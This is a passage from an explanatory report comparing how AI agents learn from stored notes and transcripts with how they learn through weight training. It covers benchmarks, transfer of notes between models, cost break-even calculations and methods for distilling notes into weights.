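The objection mostly doesn't apply to the verdict version, because the agent isn't shown the correct actions after a failure. It can only repeat what once worked and avoid what didn't. The verdict version's smaller gain is therefore the better guide for a company whose agents find out only whether a case went well.

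### Handing one model's notes to another

In a second experiment, each model worked with the store that the other had built from corrections. The stores were read-only, so nothing changed between rounds:

| Model | Own baseline | With the other model's store |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% |

Mistral Large did better with Sonnet 5's notes than with its own, which took it to 17.0% overall and about 24% in the last round. Sonnet 5 also gained from the notes of a much weaker model, though less than from its own. With the other's notes, each model succeeded about 31% of the time on tasks it had never solved alone but the other had solved while building its store. Sonnet 5 had only seven such tasks, so the similar rates may be a coincidence.

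Storing lessons as text rather than in weights has a practical advantage for a company. The bank could replace its model and keep its notes, or let a cheap model use lessons that an expensive one wrote.

The researchers also take the transfer as evidence that the stores contain more than cached answers. This argument is weak, because an answer key would help a second model too. Much of the transferred content was corrections from the benchmark, which both models would have received. A stronger test would give the second model new tasks governed by the same policies.

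### Database questions that don't repeat

One series in CL-Bench avoids the answer-key problem. An agent answers 40 different questions about a product-review database whose names and formats are deliberately confusing. For instance, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of them it leaves unused. Halfway through, the table names and some formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

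In Anthropic's database experiment, only a folder of notes carried over from one question to the next. According to *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, the notes raised the average score from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. When all the answers were right, Opus 5.5 went from about five queries per question to between two and three. The agent without notes could explore the same database, so the improvement came from not having to work out the database's quirks again.

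The older Opus 5 gained more from notes than its successors, rising from 0.564 to about 0.82. The newer models started higher but finished at about the same level, according to 机器之心. Without being told to, Sonnet 5 read its notes before answering nine times out of ten, far more often than the older Sonnet 4.6.

Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit of memory when told to record only failures. A test that uses a single set of instructions can therefore make memory look useless when the problem is what the agent was told to write.

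These results are stronger evidence of learning than the banking test, because the questions differ. But Anthropic sells both the models and the memory feature, and the series is one of six in the benchmark. The agent also saw the correct answer after every question, and few databases have someone to provide it.

### What happened across the whole benchmark

CL-Bench comes from researchers at Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Snorkel AI. Snorkel supplies training data and benchmarks, so the team had no memory product of its own to promote. The tasks include fixing bugs in a shared codebase and forecasting furniture sales, and two or three specialists in each field reviewed them. CL-Bench compares several memory systems with the simplest method, which keeps the whole history of earlier tasks in the context window.

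These are some of the results on the leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, as of late November 2026. A score of 0 is what GPT-5.4 achieves without memory and 1 is the maximum. The gain compares each system with its own no-memory version:

| Model | Memory | Score | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history | 0.196 | 0.241 | $30.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model edits | 0.132 | 0.182 | $31.53 |
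| GPT-5.4 | Whole history | 0.189 | 0.189 | $18.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | 0.148 | 0.224 | $18.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model edits | 0.104 | 0.156 | $14.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, the evolving playbook | 0.066 | 0.077 | $62.75 |

Every system in the table improved with experience, but the best achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Keeping the whole history gave the highest score for both models. ACE produced less than half the gain of keeping the history, at more than three times the cost.

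Mem0 shows why a test needs to measure both the gain and the final score. The Mem0 agent improved more than plain GPT-5.4 given the whole history, but its final score was lower, so it must have started from a lower score. A seller could truthfully advertise Mem0's larger gain even though the simpler system would do better work for the customer.

Companies may still need notes, because the longest series has only 120 tasks, and a support desk with a thousand calls a day would fill any context window within a morning. The comparison shows how much useful information these systems lose when they condense experience. Asawa and colleagues also found that agents with the full history relied too heavily on the most recent tasks, and that systems often kept an early wrong belief even when feedback contradicted it.

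The newest Claude model on the leaderboard is Opus 4.7, and later Claude models take better notes. It would be useful to see Opus 5.5 run on all six series, with notes and with its whole history.

### When memory saves nothing

Continual-ARC, a newer benchmark, presents small grid puzzles that return later with fresh inputs, so the agent can reuse a stored rule but not a stored answer. The agent has 16 points per puzzle. It loses one for each wrong submission or demonstration, and all 16 if it never solves the puzzle. If memory works, the agent should lose fewer points on returning puzzles.

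*Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) reports that three agent harnesses running GPT-6 Luna saved almost nothing with their standard settings. One of them, hermes-agent, loaded its skill files on nearly all of the 175 returns, but the general advice in them did not change the cost. Another, prime-agent, never created its store in 600 sessions.

On 46 returns, hermes-agent received notes that named the specific puzzle. It solved 52% of these, compared with 81% of the others. The notes may have distracted the agent, or it may have written them mainly for the hardest puzzles. The raw percentages can't show which explanation is right.

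The same harnesses saved between 17% and 62% of the budget that learning could save when the researchers told them to keep one working program for each puzzle. An instruction about what to record made memory useful here but ruined it in Anthropic's test, probably because a working program can be reused directly, while a list of failures leaves out the answers that the agent has already confirmed. Retrieval also matters, since another setup that Lorica describes had stored the right rules but usually failed to load them.

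Developers have also reported negative results from real work. theahura (2026), in *Agentics*, found that letting agents search transcripts of earlier sessions didn't help on software tasks when the agents had other sources of context. Automatically extracting lessons from the transcripts didn't help much either unless a person was involved. The post gives no figures, but theahura had built a company's product around such transcripts and so had reason to hope they would help.

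### Figures from customers

Companies that use the products report the largest improvements. In Anthropic's launch material for built-in memory, Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, reports 97% fewer first-pass errors (mistakes in an agent's first attempt at a task). Nobody outside the companies has audited this figure. Unofficial notes on an Anthropic talk, published by jc-aiwiki, put the reduction at 90%. That would leave 100 of every 1,000 original errors, compared with 30 for a 97% reduction.

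Either could be true of a narrow task in which one mistake recurs. If a bank's agent makes 97 of its 100 errors by ordering cards before freezing them, a single line in a file can remove nearly all of them. To judge whether the result would apply elsewhere, a reader would need the number of tasks, the kinds of error and the results of the same agent without memory. Suppliers also choose which customers to quote, and are unlikely to choose one whose agents did not improve.

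### What predicts a gain

How much an agent improves seems to depend mostly on how often the same situations recur. In the banking test, nearly all the improvement came when a situation came up again, and in the database series every question involved the same quirks. An agent that handles stolen cards every day should therefore improve more than one that handles unusual inheritances.

The knowledge also has to be missing from the model and hard to find elsewhere, like a bank's unwritten practices. A coding agent can often learn what a function is for by reading the code, which may explain why old transcripts added nothing in theahura's work.

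Better feedback appears to help a great deal. In the banking test, the better kind led to 22 newly solved tasks and the other kind to 5. Both kinds were always correct and arrived immediately. At a real bank, a customer may say a problem is solved when it isn't, or complain three weeks later, and the test doesn't show how much of the gain would remain if feedback were sometimes wrong or late.

A more capable model writes better notes and acts on them better. Corrections closed about 20% of the gap between Sonnet 5's baseline and a perfect score, compared with 11% for Mistral Large. But general ability doesn't reliably predict the size of the gain. On the CL-Bench leaderboard, with the whole history in the context window, Sonnet 4.6 gained more than the larger Opus 4.7, and Gemini 3 Flash gained 0.155 while the more powerful Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.036.

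Part of the explanation may be how readily a model accepts outside advice. Megagon Labs' *Memory-Augmented Learning for LLM Agents Without Fine-Tuning* summarises a study in which six models critiqued their own answers, using the correct answers as a guide. The system stored critiques of single cases and general guidance drawn from them, then retrieved both for new questions on topics such as medicine and people's preferences. The best strategy tested scored 8.1 percentage points higher than the models did unaided, roughly the same gain as Memento's on factual questions. It scored 4.6 points higher than retrieval alone, so nearly half of the improvement didn't require the critiques. Reasoning models also used about 32% fewer thinking tokens, because the critiques already supplied some of the reasoning.

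The researchers measured each model's suggestibility, or how receptive it is to outside reasoning, and found that more suggestible models tended to learn more. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match, so suggestibility accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in how the models ranked on learning. Megagon Labs also warns that a model that readily accepts good reasoning may be just as open to bad or hostile reasoning. At the bank, a model that quickly learned to freeze stolen cards could just as quickly follow a faulty note to freeze every card.

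## How does learning in memory compare with training the weights?

The bank could also train the model's weights so that the agent freezes stolen cards without reading a note. The bank would need a model whose weights it can change, such as an open-weight model.

### What training involves

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make examples of good work more probable, as in behaviour cloning. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts. In a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets an advantage that compares its reward with the rest of the group:

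advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training then makes the actions in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Suppose the bank's agent attempts a theft case four times in a test system and succeeds once. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

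The score doesn't identify the step that mattered, so the model may need thousands of attempts to learn that the freeze made the difference. A model that reads the message "invalid card status" may work out the cause from one transcript.

Changing every weight in a large model takes a lot of computing power. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Continual Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models via Program Memory* (2026) describes, leaves the original weight matrix W₀ alone and trains two narrow matrices, L and R, whose product adds a correction:

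W = W₀ + LRᵀ

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights. If L and R are each 16 columns wide, training sets only 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Together, such small matrices form an adapter, which a developer can store in a separate file.

### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared GRPO with a method that changes only the prompt, the model's standing instructions. GEPA works as follows:

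1. It picks a prompt from a pool and runs it on three training tasks.
2. A model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, then rewrites the prompt.
3. If the new prompt does better on the same three tasks, it joins the pool and GEPA scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.
4. GEPA chooses the next prompt to improve from those that score best on at least one validation task. Always improving the overall leader tends to get stuck.

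The table shows the results with Qwen3 8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. GRPO made 24,000 attempts on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
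| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA averaged 54.9 and GRPO 48.9, up from 45.2 with the original prompts. GEPA used most of its attempts for validation and needed only 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompts.

On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's lead over GRPO was largest, GEPA's feedback listed the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. GRPO did better on the AIME problems, where there is little to explain beyond the right answer. Being able to use detailed feedback is an advantage of learning through text, but the experiment can't show how much of GEPA's lead it explains. In most runs, GRPO trained only an adapter, although a check on HoVer that trained all the weights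 found a similar gap. Other projects have given GRPO hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a longer run might have narrowed the difference.

### Training-Free GRPO: cheap notes, smaller gains

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from Tencent, keeps GRPO's groups of attempts but replaces the numerical advantage with a written one. The model attempts each of 100 mathematics problems five times. Where some attempts succeed and others fail, it compares them and writes down what made the difference. It then adds, changes or deletes entries in a list of lessons, which goes into the context window for later problems. After three passes, the team tested the list on AIME competition problems, with a tool for running code:

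| Model | What changed | Approximate cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, 671 billion weights | Nothing | – | 80.0% | 67.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Lessons in context | $18 | 82.7% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Nothing | – | 29.1% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Lessons in context | $4 | 33.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Nothing | – | 29.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Weights, by reinforcement learning (ReTool) | $10,000 | 67.0% | 49.3% |

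Even without lessons, the large model beat the smaller models whose training cost $10,000 or more. The Tencent team emphasises that it beat them with $18 worth of lessons, but the two Qwen models offer a closer comparison because they are the same size and started from similar scores. Lessons added 4 to 6 points, while training added 26 to 37. On the 2024 problems, each point cost about $1 with lessons and about $270 with training, but the model with lessons scored far below the trained one.

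The lessons didn't always help, either. QwQ-32B, another open model, answered 27.5% of a set of web research questions correctly on the first try without the lessons and 25.5% with them.

### SkillOpt: moving a skill between harnesses

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) improves a skill file using several techniques borrowed from training weights. An agent attempts a batch of 40 tasks. A second model reads the transcripts and proposes small additions, deletions and replacements, and the system applies at most four of them per step by default. It keeps the revised file only if the score on separate validation tasks rises. It also records rejected edits so that the second model doesn't propose them again.

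The team, from Microsoft and three Chinese universities, tested the method on six benchmarks. With GPT-5.5, the average score rose from 58.8 without a skill to 82.3 with one. In a separate series of runs on spreadsheet tasks, the team varied the amount of training data. The score was 41.8 without a skill, 47.5 with a single training example, 69.0 with a fifth of the training set and 78.0 with the full set. Each finished skill contained only one to four accepted edits.

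Yang and colleagues also developed skills in one harness and used them in another, with GPT-5.5 in both:

| Task | Skill moved | No skill | Moved skill | Skill developed in the new harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | Codex to Claude Code | 22.1 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Spreadsheets | Claude Code to Codex | 27.5 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | Codex to Claude Code | 40.8 | 42.4 | 56.5 |
| Mathematics | Claude Code to Codex | 35.2 | 48.0 | 78.4 |

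Microsoft's summary of the work, *SkillOpt*, interprets the jump from 22.1 to 81.8 as a sign that the skill contains general workflow knowledge. Some of that knowledge is about the test, such as the instruction to write calculated values into cells instead of formulas because the grading program reads the values. An agent without this instruction can solve a task and still be marked wrong, which may partly explain the low starting scores. The mathematics skills kept much less of their benefit when they were transferred.

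SkillOpt matched or beat every other text method in the study, but Yang and colleagues didn't train any weights for comparison. A trained model could also have been moved from Codex to Claude Code, but nobody knows how its score would have compared.

### The same model, trained both ways

In the most controlled comparison, Mirtaheri and colleagues gave one open model, Qwen3.5-9B, related tasks in four environments. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, which counted towards its score, and only then learned from them. One version used GRPO to train an adapter. Another kept its weights fixed and reread transcripts of its earlier successes:

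| Environment | Tasks | No learning | Weights | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in one code repository | 22 | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% |
| Handling files in simulated apps | 21 | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% |
| Taking measurements in a text-based laboratory | 22 | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% |
| Repairing queries for one database | 44 | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% |
| Average | | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% |

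Transcripts helped more than twice as much as GRPO on average, probably because the agent could copy facts about its environment from them. In the file tasks, for example, it almost stopped looking up how the apps worked. But it began to skip checks that each new task needed. On the database, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without first running one, whereas the agent with trained weights kept checking more often. An agent that used both methods averaged 51.6%.

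The database was also the only environment where training the weights matched or slightly beat learning in memory, and it had twice as many tasks as the others. Training may catch up when there are more tasks to learn from, though one environment is weak evidence for that. Another way of training the weights, in which the model learned to imitate how it behaved after seeing hints, did slightly worse than no learning.

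### When does training pay for itself?

A lesson trained into the weights takes up no space in the context window, so it can save money if the agent uses it often enough. Suppose the bank's agent loads a 2,000-token note in each of 10,000 sessions. That adds 20 million input tokens, which cost $60 at an assumed price of $3 per million, or 0.6 cents per session.

Training that makes the note unnecessary pays for itself after N sessions:

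N = F / (0.002 · k · p)

Here F is the cost of the training run, p is the price per million input tokens and k is the number of times the model reads the note in a session. The figure of 20 million assumes k = 1, but the harness resends the whole context at each step, so the model reads the note 30 times in a 30-step session.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider saves its calculations for the text at the start of the context and reuses them when the next request starts with the same text. The table assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and ignores the cost of filling the cache. The $10,000 run corresponds to the Tencent team's estimate for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion weights, and the $100 run is an invented price for training a small adapter on examples:

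| Use of the note in a session | Cost over 10,000 sessions | Break-even for a $100 run | Break-even for a $10,000 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reading, full price | $60 | 17,000 sessions | 1.7 million |
| 1 reading, cached | $6 | 170,000 | 17 million |
| 30 readings, full price | $1,800 | 560 | 56,000 |
| 30 readings, cached | $180 | 5,600 | 560,000 |

At these prices, caching makes the break-even point ten times as far away. A support desk with 1,000 calls a day and 30 cached readings per call would recover $100 of training costs within a week, but $10,000 only after about 18 months. By then the bank may well have switched to a newer model or changed its card procedure, and either change would require another training run. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the dedicated servers a trained model may need.

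Producing good notes also uses tokens. SkillOpt's spreadsheet skill is 1,995 tokens long, almost exactly the length in the example, and developing it took 21.4 million tokens. About 10,000 sessions would use that many if each read the skill once. In dollars, optimising a prompt is usually cheap. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) puts a full run of its method at under $20, and GEPA's runs with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 for all six benchmarks.

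The calculation changes if the note keeps growing. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA expanded a coding agent's instructions from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, partly by adding exact file paths and error messages from individual tasks. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (Farhat and Desmond, 2026) avoids this growth by retrieving only a limited set of related strategies for each question, so the cost per session stays roughly constant as the store grows.

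### Does some learning need new weights?

Some researchers argue that an agent can't learn everything it needs from notes. Models are bad at handling many interrelated ideas in their context window, and they often can't tell which insight from past attempts would help them succeed at a task they now fail. Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because nobody has to put the lesson into words. An experienced bank clerk may recognise an impostor from dozens of small signs without being able to list them. A note such as "be careful with callers who hesitate" would capture very little of that skill, but training on thousands of scored calls might capture more.

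*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) ran a similar test with Qwen3-8B. The model read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. A single report contains only a weak signal, and the model was right about half the time before training. A fine-tuning method that kept the model close to its previous version eventually reached about 62% accuracy on later years. GEPA and the playbook system ACE learned nothing useful for later years, and GEPA's prompt filled up with generic financial advice. Changing the weights wasn't enough by itself, because GRPO, which trains the weights, also got worse. It gives a lucky guess about a share price the same reward as a good one.

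In another test from the same study, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved its financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Of the eight methods tested, only the fine-tuning method finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. This is weaker evidence for training than it looks, because GEPA had to carry a single prompt from stage to stage. A bank could keep the financial and biology prompts in separate files.

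Fine-tuning did worse than GEPA when facts changed. Between the first and third monthly updates from Wikipedia, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from 0.30 to 0.15 with fine-tuning and from 0.32 to 0.26 with GEPA. GEPA also learned the new facts best.

The main reply to the argument for training the weights is that longer context windows and stronger models will remove the difficulty. The study of annual reports used a small model with its reasoning mode switched off, and newer models are much better at drawing lessons from experience, as in Anthropic's database experiment. Long contexts also hurt performance less than they used to. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded a prompt with many other puzzles, accuracy fell only slightly.

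But the model could ignore that padding, so the result is weak evidence about whether it can connect many ideas. The AgingBench experiments come closer to testing this, because agents had to keep track of changing values and struggled even when they could see the full history. The reply therefore seems more convincing about finding the right insight than about handling many related facts at once.

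Weights and context also differ in how well a model can apply new information. A 2025 study by Lampinen and colleagues, cited by Mirtaheri and colleagues, found that models can generalise more flexibly from material in context than from fine-tuning on it. A known weakness of fine-tuning is that a model trained on "Ana Ruiz runs the fraud team" may be unable to say who runs the fraud team, though it can answer easily when the sentence is in its context. But in tests of CLaaS, a 2026 system that updates an agent's weights while people use it, weight updates beat in-context learning at following deliberately difficult instructions.

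### What lasts, and what can be removed

A new model can use notes that another model wrote, as when Mistral Large worked from the notes Sonnet 5 had stored. With training, the bank has to start again when it changes models. For this reason, Letta, which sells memory software, expects learned notes to become more valuable than the weights.

A note is also easy to remove. If a customer asks the bank to forget something, it can delete the line, along with any copies in transcripts, old versions and merged entries. A lesson trained into the model's weights can't be deleted this way. The bank could return to an older copy of the model, but it would lose everything the model had learned since. If the lesson is in a separate adapter, the bank can remove the adapter without changing the original weights, but it would also lose everything else in the adapter. Privacy is harder to protect if one trained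 model serves many customers, because details from one person's case could appear in another's.

On the other hand, a trained habit is present in every session, whereas the agent has to find and follow a note. But training only makes the right action more likely, so a bank that must never replace a stolen card before freezing it would need a hook to enforce that order, whether the agent learned it from training or from notes.

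Repeated training also risks catastrophic forgetting. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that even small changes to shared weights add up if the updates never stop. The paper compares adapters with a large lookup table inside the model, where training changes only the rows that the current task uses. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests adapters as stores of knowledge and recommends them as a complement to retrieval and in-context learning.

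Cursor keeps updating the weights of its completion model by reinforcement learning, and the task suits this unusually well. The model suggests short pieces of code as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each one within seconds. A bad suggestion does little harm, and many people use the same model. The bank's agent works on longer tasks and often gets its feedback late.

Researchers are now trying frequent weight updates on agents that do longer tasks. Besides CLaaS, Mirtaheri and colleagues cite ASCENT, an October 2026 system that trains an agent on its own verified experience as it moves from task to task. At the bank, a system like this would need a reliable way to verify each case before training on it, because a wrong lesson would be much harder to remove from the weights than from a memory file.

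## When and how are lessons moved from memory into weights?

The bank can combine notes and training by keeping a new lesson as a note for some months, correcting it if it turns out to be wrong, and training it into the weights once it has proved reliable. Letta predicts that agents will eventually do this, mainly to save the space and cost of loading notes.

Some knowledge also works better when the agent doesn't have to look it up. In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) studied agents that operate phone apps. Training the agents on the positions of buttons and search fields raised their success rate by 6.7 percentage points, while giving them the same information as notes raised it by 1.8 points.

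A small model may also be unable to use a larger model's notes. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave smaller Qwen3 models the notes that Qwen3-8B had written about mathematics problems, and found that the notes could lower the smaller models' accuracy. Training the smaller models to imitate Qwen3-8B as it used those notes raised their accuracy.

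### Distillation, step by step

In distillation, one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. To move notes into weights, both can start as copies of the same model, but only the teacher sees the notes. The basic method, context distillation, dates from 2021:

1. The teacher works through a set of tasks with the notes in its context window. For each token of its answers, the system records what the teacher wrote or how probable it found the alternatives.
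2. The student gets the same tasks without the notes.
3. Training adjusts the student's weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's.

Ye and colleagues, at Microsoft, changed one thing: the student writes the answers, and the teacher judges them token by token. The loss is

loss = average of KL( π(· | x, h; θ) ‖ π_T(· | m, x, h) )

Here x is the task, h is the answer so far and m is the notes. The first distribution is the student's prediction of the next token without the notes, and the second is the teacher's prediction with them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are and is zero when they match. The average is over all tokens in the student's answers.

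Suppose the bank's agent must either freeze a stolen card or order the replacement at once. With the note, the teacher freezes first 90% of the time. Without it, the student does so 20% of the time. The divergence is

0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36

Once training has brought the student to 80%, it is only 0.04.

It matters whether the teacher or the student writes the training answers. A teacher that nearly always freezes the card will rarely get the message "invalid card status", so a student trained only on the teacher's transcripts wouldn't learn how to recover when it fails to freeze the card. If the student writes the answers, it makes that mistake during training and learns what to do next from the teacher's probabilities.

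In the experiments, a model solved problems and wrote general lessons from them without seeing the correct answers. The team then trained the lessons into the weights in 50 steps. Frozen Lake is a text game in which the player has to avoid holes:

| Test | No notes | Notes in context | Trained on the teacher's answers | Trained on the student's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 77.6% | 78.5% | 79.7% |
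| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3% | 20.2% | 22.9% | 26.5% |

The trained models did better without notes than the untrained model did with them, partly because training gave them practice on additional problems. Their scores are somewhat inflated because the team saved a copy of the model every two steps and kept the one with the best test score. On a separate test of following instructions, the models in the last column scored about the same as before training, which suggests little forgetting.

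The teacher should stay fixed during training. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the student reached 53.9% with a fixed teacher but only 18.8% when the teacher changed along with the student.

Distillation can affect how a model words its answers. *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026) reports that the model afterwards made more use of words such as "strategy" and "lesson", which had labelled parts of the memory during training. It also cites earlier work in which models learned to refer to a solution they could no longer see. The bank's agent might similarly start telling customers about a note it no longer has.

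Leaving the notes in the memory bank can also hurt performance. *When Context Returns* (2026) shows that a distilled model can perform worse when given its old notes again, because training controlled only how it behaves without them. The proposed remedy is a loss term that keeps the model's answers with the notes close to its answers without them.

### Turning notes into training examples

Training a note into a model's weights requires example situations in which to apply it. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) distinguishes distillation based on a single question from distillation based on many questions about the same text, which the model answers while it can still read the text. The second kind aims to make the whole text available to the trained model. For example, a model could write 200 imaginary calls based on the entry on stolen cards. Some should be about cracked cards, so that the trained model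 also learns when not to freeze a card.

A model can learn to write better training data for itself. MIT EECS's *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes training data from new information. A copy of the model trains on the data. If the copy then answers questions better, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write data of that kind.

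Trained caches are a compromise between notes and weights. *Cartridges* (2025) replaces the calculations that prompt caching saves for a text with a much smaller trained cache, called a cartridge. The model writes questions and answers about the text, and training adjusts the cartridge until the model answers with it as it would with the text. The model's weights stay frozen. According to *Cartridges at Scale* (2026), a cartridge is 10 to 100 times smaller than the original cache, so a 20,000-token card handbook would take the space of 200 to 2,000 tokens.

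Cartridges did better than LoRA adapters trained for the same purpose, and a model can use several at once. The bank could also delete one without retraining anything. But a person can't read a cartridge. And since it consists of one model's internal numbers, the bank would have to train a new one when it changed models.

### Google's sleep framework

Google's method works inside the network and doesn't start from a notes file. *The sleep framework*, a Google Research post of 27 October 2026, presents it as a way for models to keep learning facts after release without catastrophic forgetting. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Language Models Need Sleep*.

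The model has several blocks of weights that change at different rates. Short-term memory consists of the context window and the fast blocks, whose contents new material soon overwrites. The slow blocks are the long-term memory. While the model is awake, it takes in new material. Before a fast block changes, the model goes through the first phase of sleep, memory consolidation:

1. The system calculates the fast block's next update but doesn't apply it yet.
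2. It adds a small set of new weights, similar to a LoRA adapter, to the next slower block.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher. The student has the updated fast block and the new weights. Training changes only the new weights, until the student's probabilities match the teacher's. It also rewards the student for continuing the teacher's texts with similar wording and meaning.
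4. The system applies the update and clears any weights that earlier sleeps had added to the fast block, which makes room for new material.

If the fast block changes every 1,000 steps and the slower one every 10,000, the model consolidates ten times before the slower block has to change. Old knowledge is safer than in ordinary fine-tuning because each round of learning gets its own weights and the rest stay frozen during the transfer. However, adding weights each round means the model keeps growing. Behrouz and colleagues suggest reserving the extra weights in advance and switching them on when needed, which would limit how much a model could learn before someone enlarged it.

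In the second phase, called dreaming, the model writes synthetic training data about what it has recently learned. It mixes in unrelated knowledge and keeps the most promising texts and a few random ones. As in SEAL, it then tests which texts improve a copy of itself and learns from the results. Anthropic's feature of the same name reorganises text instead.

In one test, models had to answer questions about encyclopedia passages they could no longer see:

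| Method | Accuracy after learning one passage | After learning 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two levels of memory | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from the self-written training data, which SEAL already had. Sleep adds another one to three points.

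The other gains are also modest. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, sleep raised Qwen3-8B's score from 73.8% to 79.2%, while another form of self-distillation reached 76.6%. The 2.6-point difference between the two methods is less than one problem out of 30. On eight grid puzzles in the style of ARC, sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%.

A translation test gives better evidence about forgetting. Models learned two languages missing from their earlier training, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model that relied on its context window lost most of what it had gained, while one with three stages of consolidation did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. These are benchmark tests, mostly on models with 8 billion weights or fewer, and they don't show what would happen to an agent that consolidated its memory every night for a year.

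### Quick changes in context, slow changes in weights

In *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need to learn both from memory and through weight updates. They propose combining a core model, a working memory for the current task and a persistent long-term memory. The system stores new experience in long-term memory immediately, and the agent uses it through its context window. Occasionally, when no task is waiting, the system replays stored experience and trains the core model on the useful part.

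Dorovatas and colleagues' main objection to relying on context alone is that a frozen model can't adapt to fundamental changes in its work. But frequent weight updates cause forgetting, make training unstable and can leave a network less able to learn. Rare updates are meant to avoid most of these problems. The researchers want them to teach the core model general abilities rather than individual facts.

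This is a position paper, so it proposes a design without testing it. It leaves open how an agent should decide which lessons are general enough to train into its weights.

### Which lessons belong in the weights?

Wu and colleagues offer a rule for this decision. They split their phone agents' experience into four kinds of item and tested each kind both as notes and as training data. They also measured two properties before any training. Recurrence is the share of unrelated tasks in the same app in which an item comes up again. State dependence is roughly how much an item stops being useful when the app is in a different state from the one in which the agent learned it:

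| Kind of item | Example from the bank | Recurrence | State dependence | Better place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the screen | Where the "freeze" button is | 0.39 | 0.10 | Weights, by 4.9 points |
| Failed action and its fix | Ordering failed, freezing first worked | 0.45 | 0.53 | Weights, by 1.5 points |
| Precondition | The card must be frozen before the order | 0.32 | 0.56 | Notes, by 4.1 points |
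| Sequence of steps | The whole replacement procedure | 0.05 | 0.66 | Notes, by 4.2 points |

In the second result, storing each item where the rule chose gave an average success rate 3.5 points higher than the better of two alternatives, training on everything or keeping everything as notes. This result is uncertain, because in half of the comparisons the difference could have been zero.

The bank would also have to ask how long the item will stay true, which the two properties don't cover. The position of a button comes up constantly and hardly depends on the case, but it changes with the next version of the card software. A lesson that has stayed true through several such changes is a better candidate for moving into weights.

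The source of a lesson also affects whether training on it helps. When Wu and colleagues trained an agent on procedures from another model family, its success rate fell by 7.5 points, although the same procedures raised it by 3.6 points when given as notes. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, smaller models did learn from a larger one, probably because they wrote the practice answers themselves instead of copying another model's steps.

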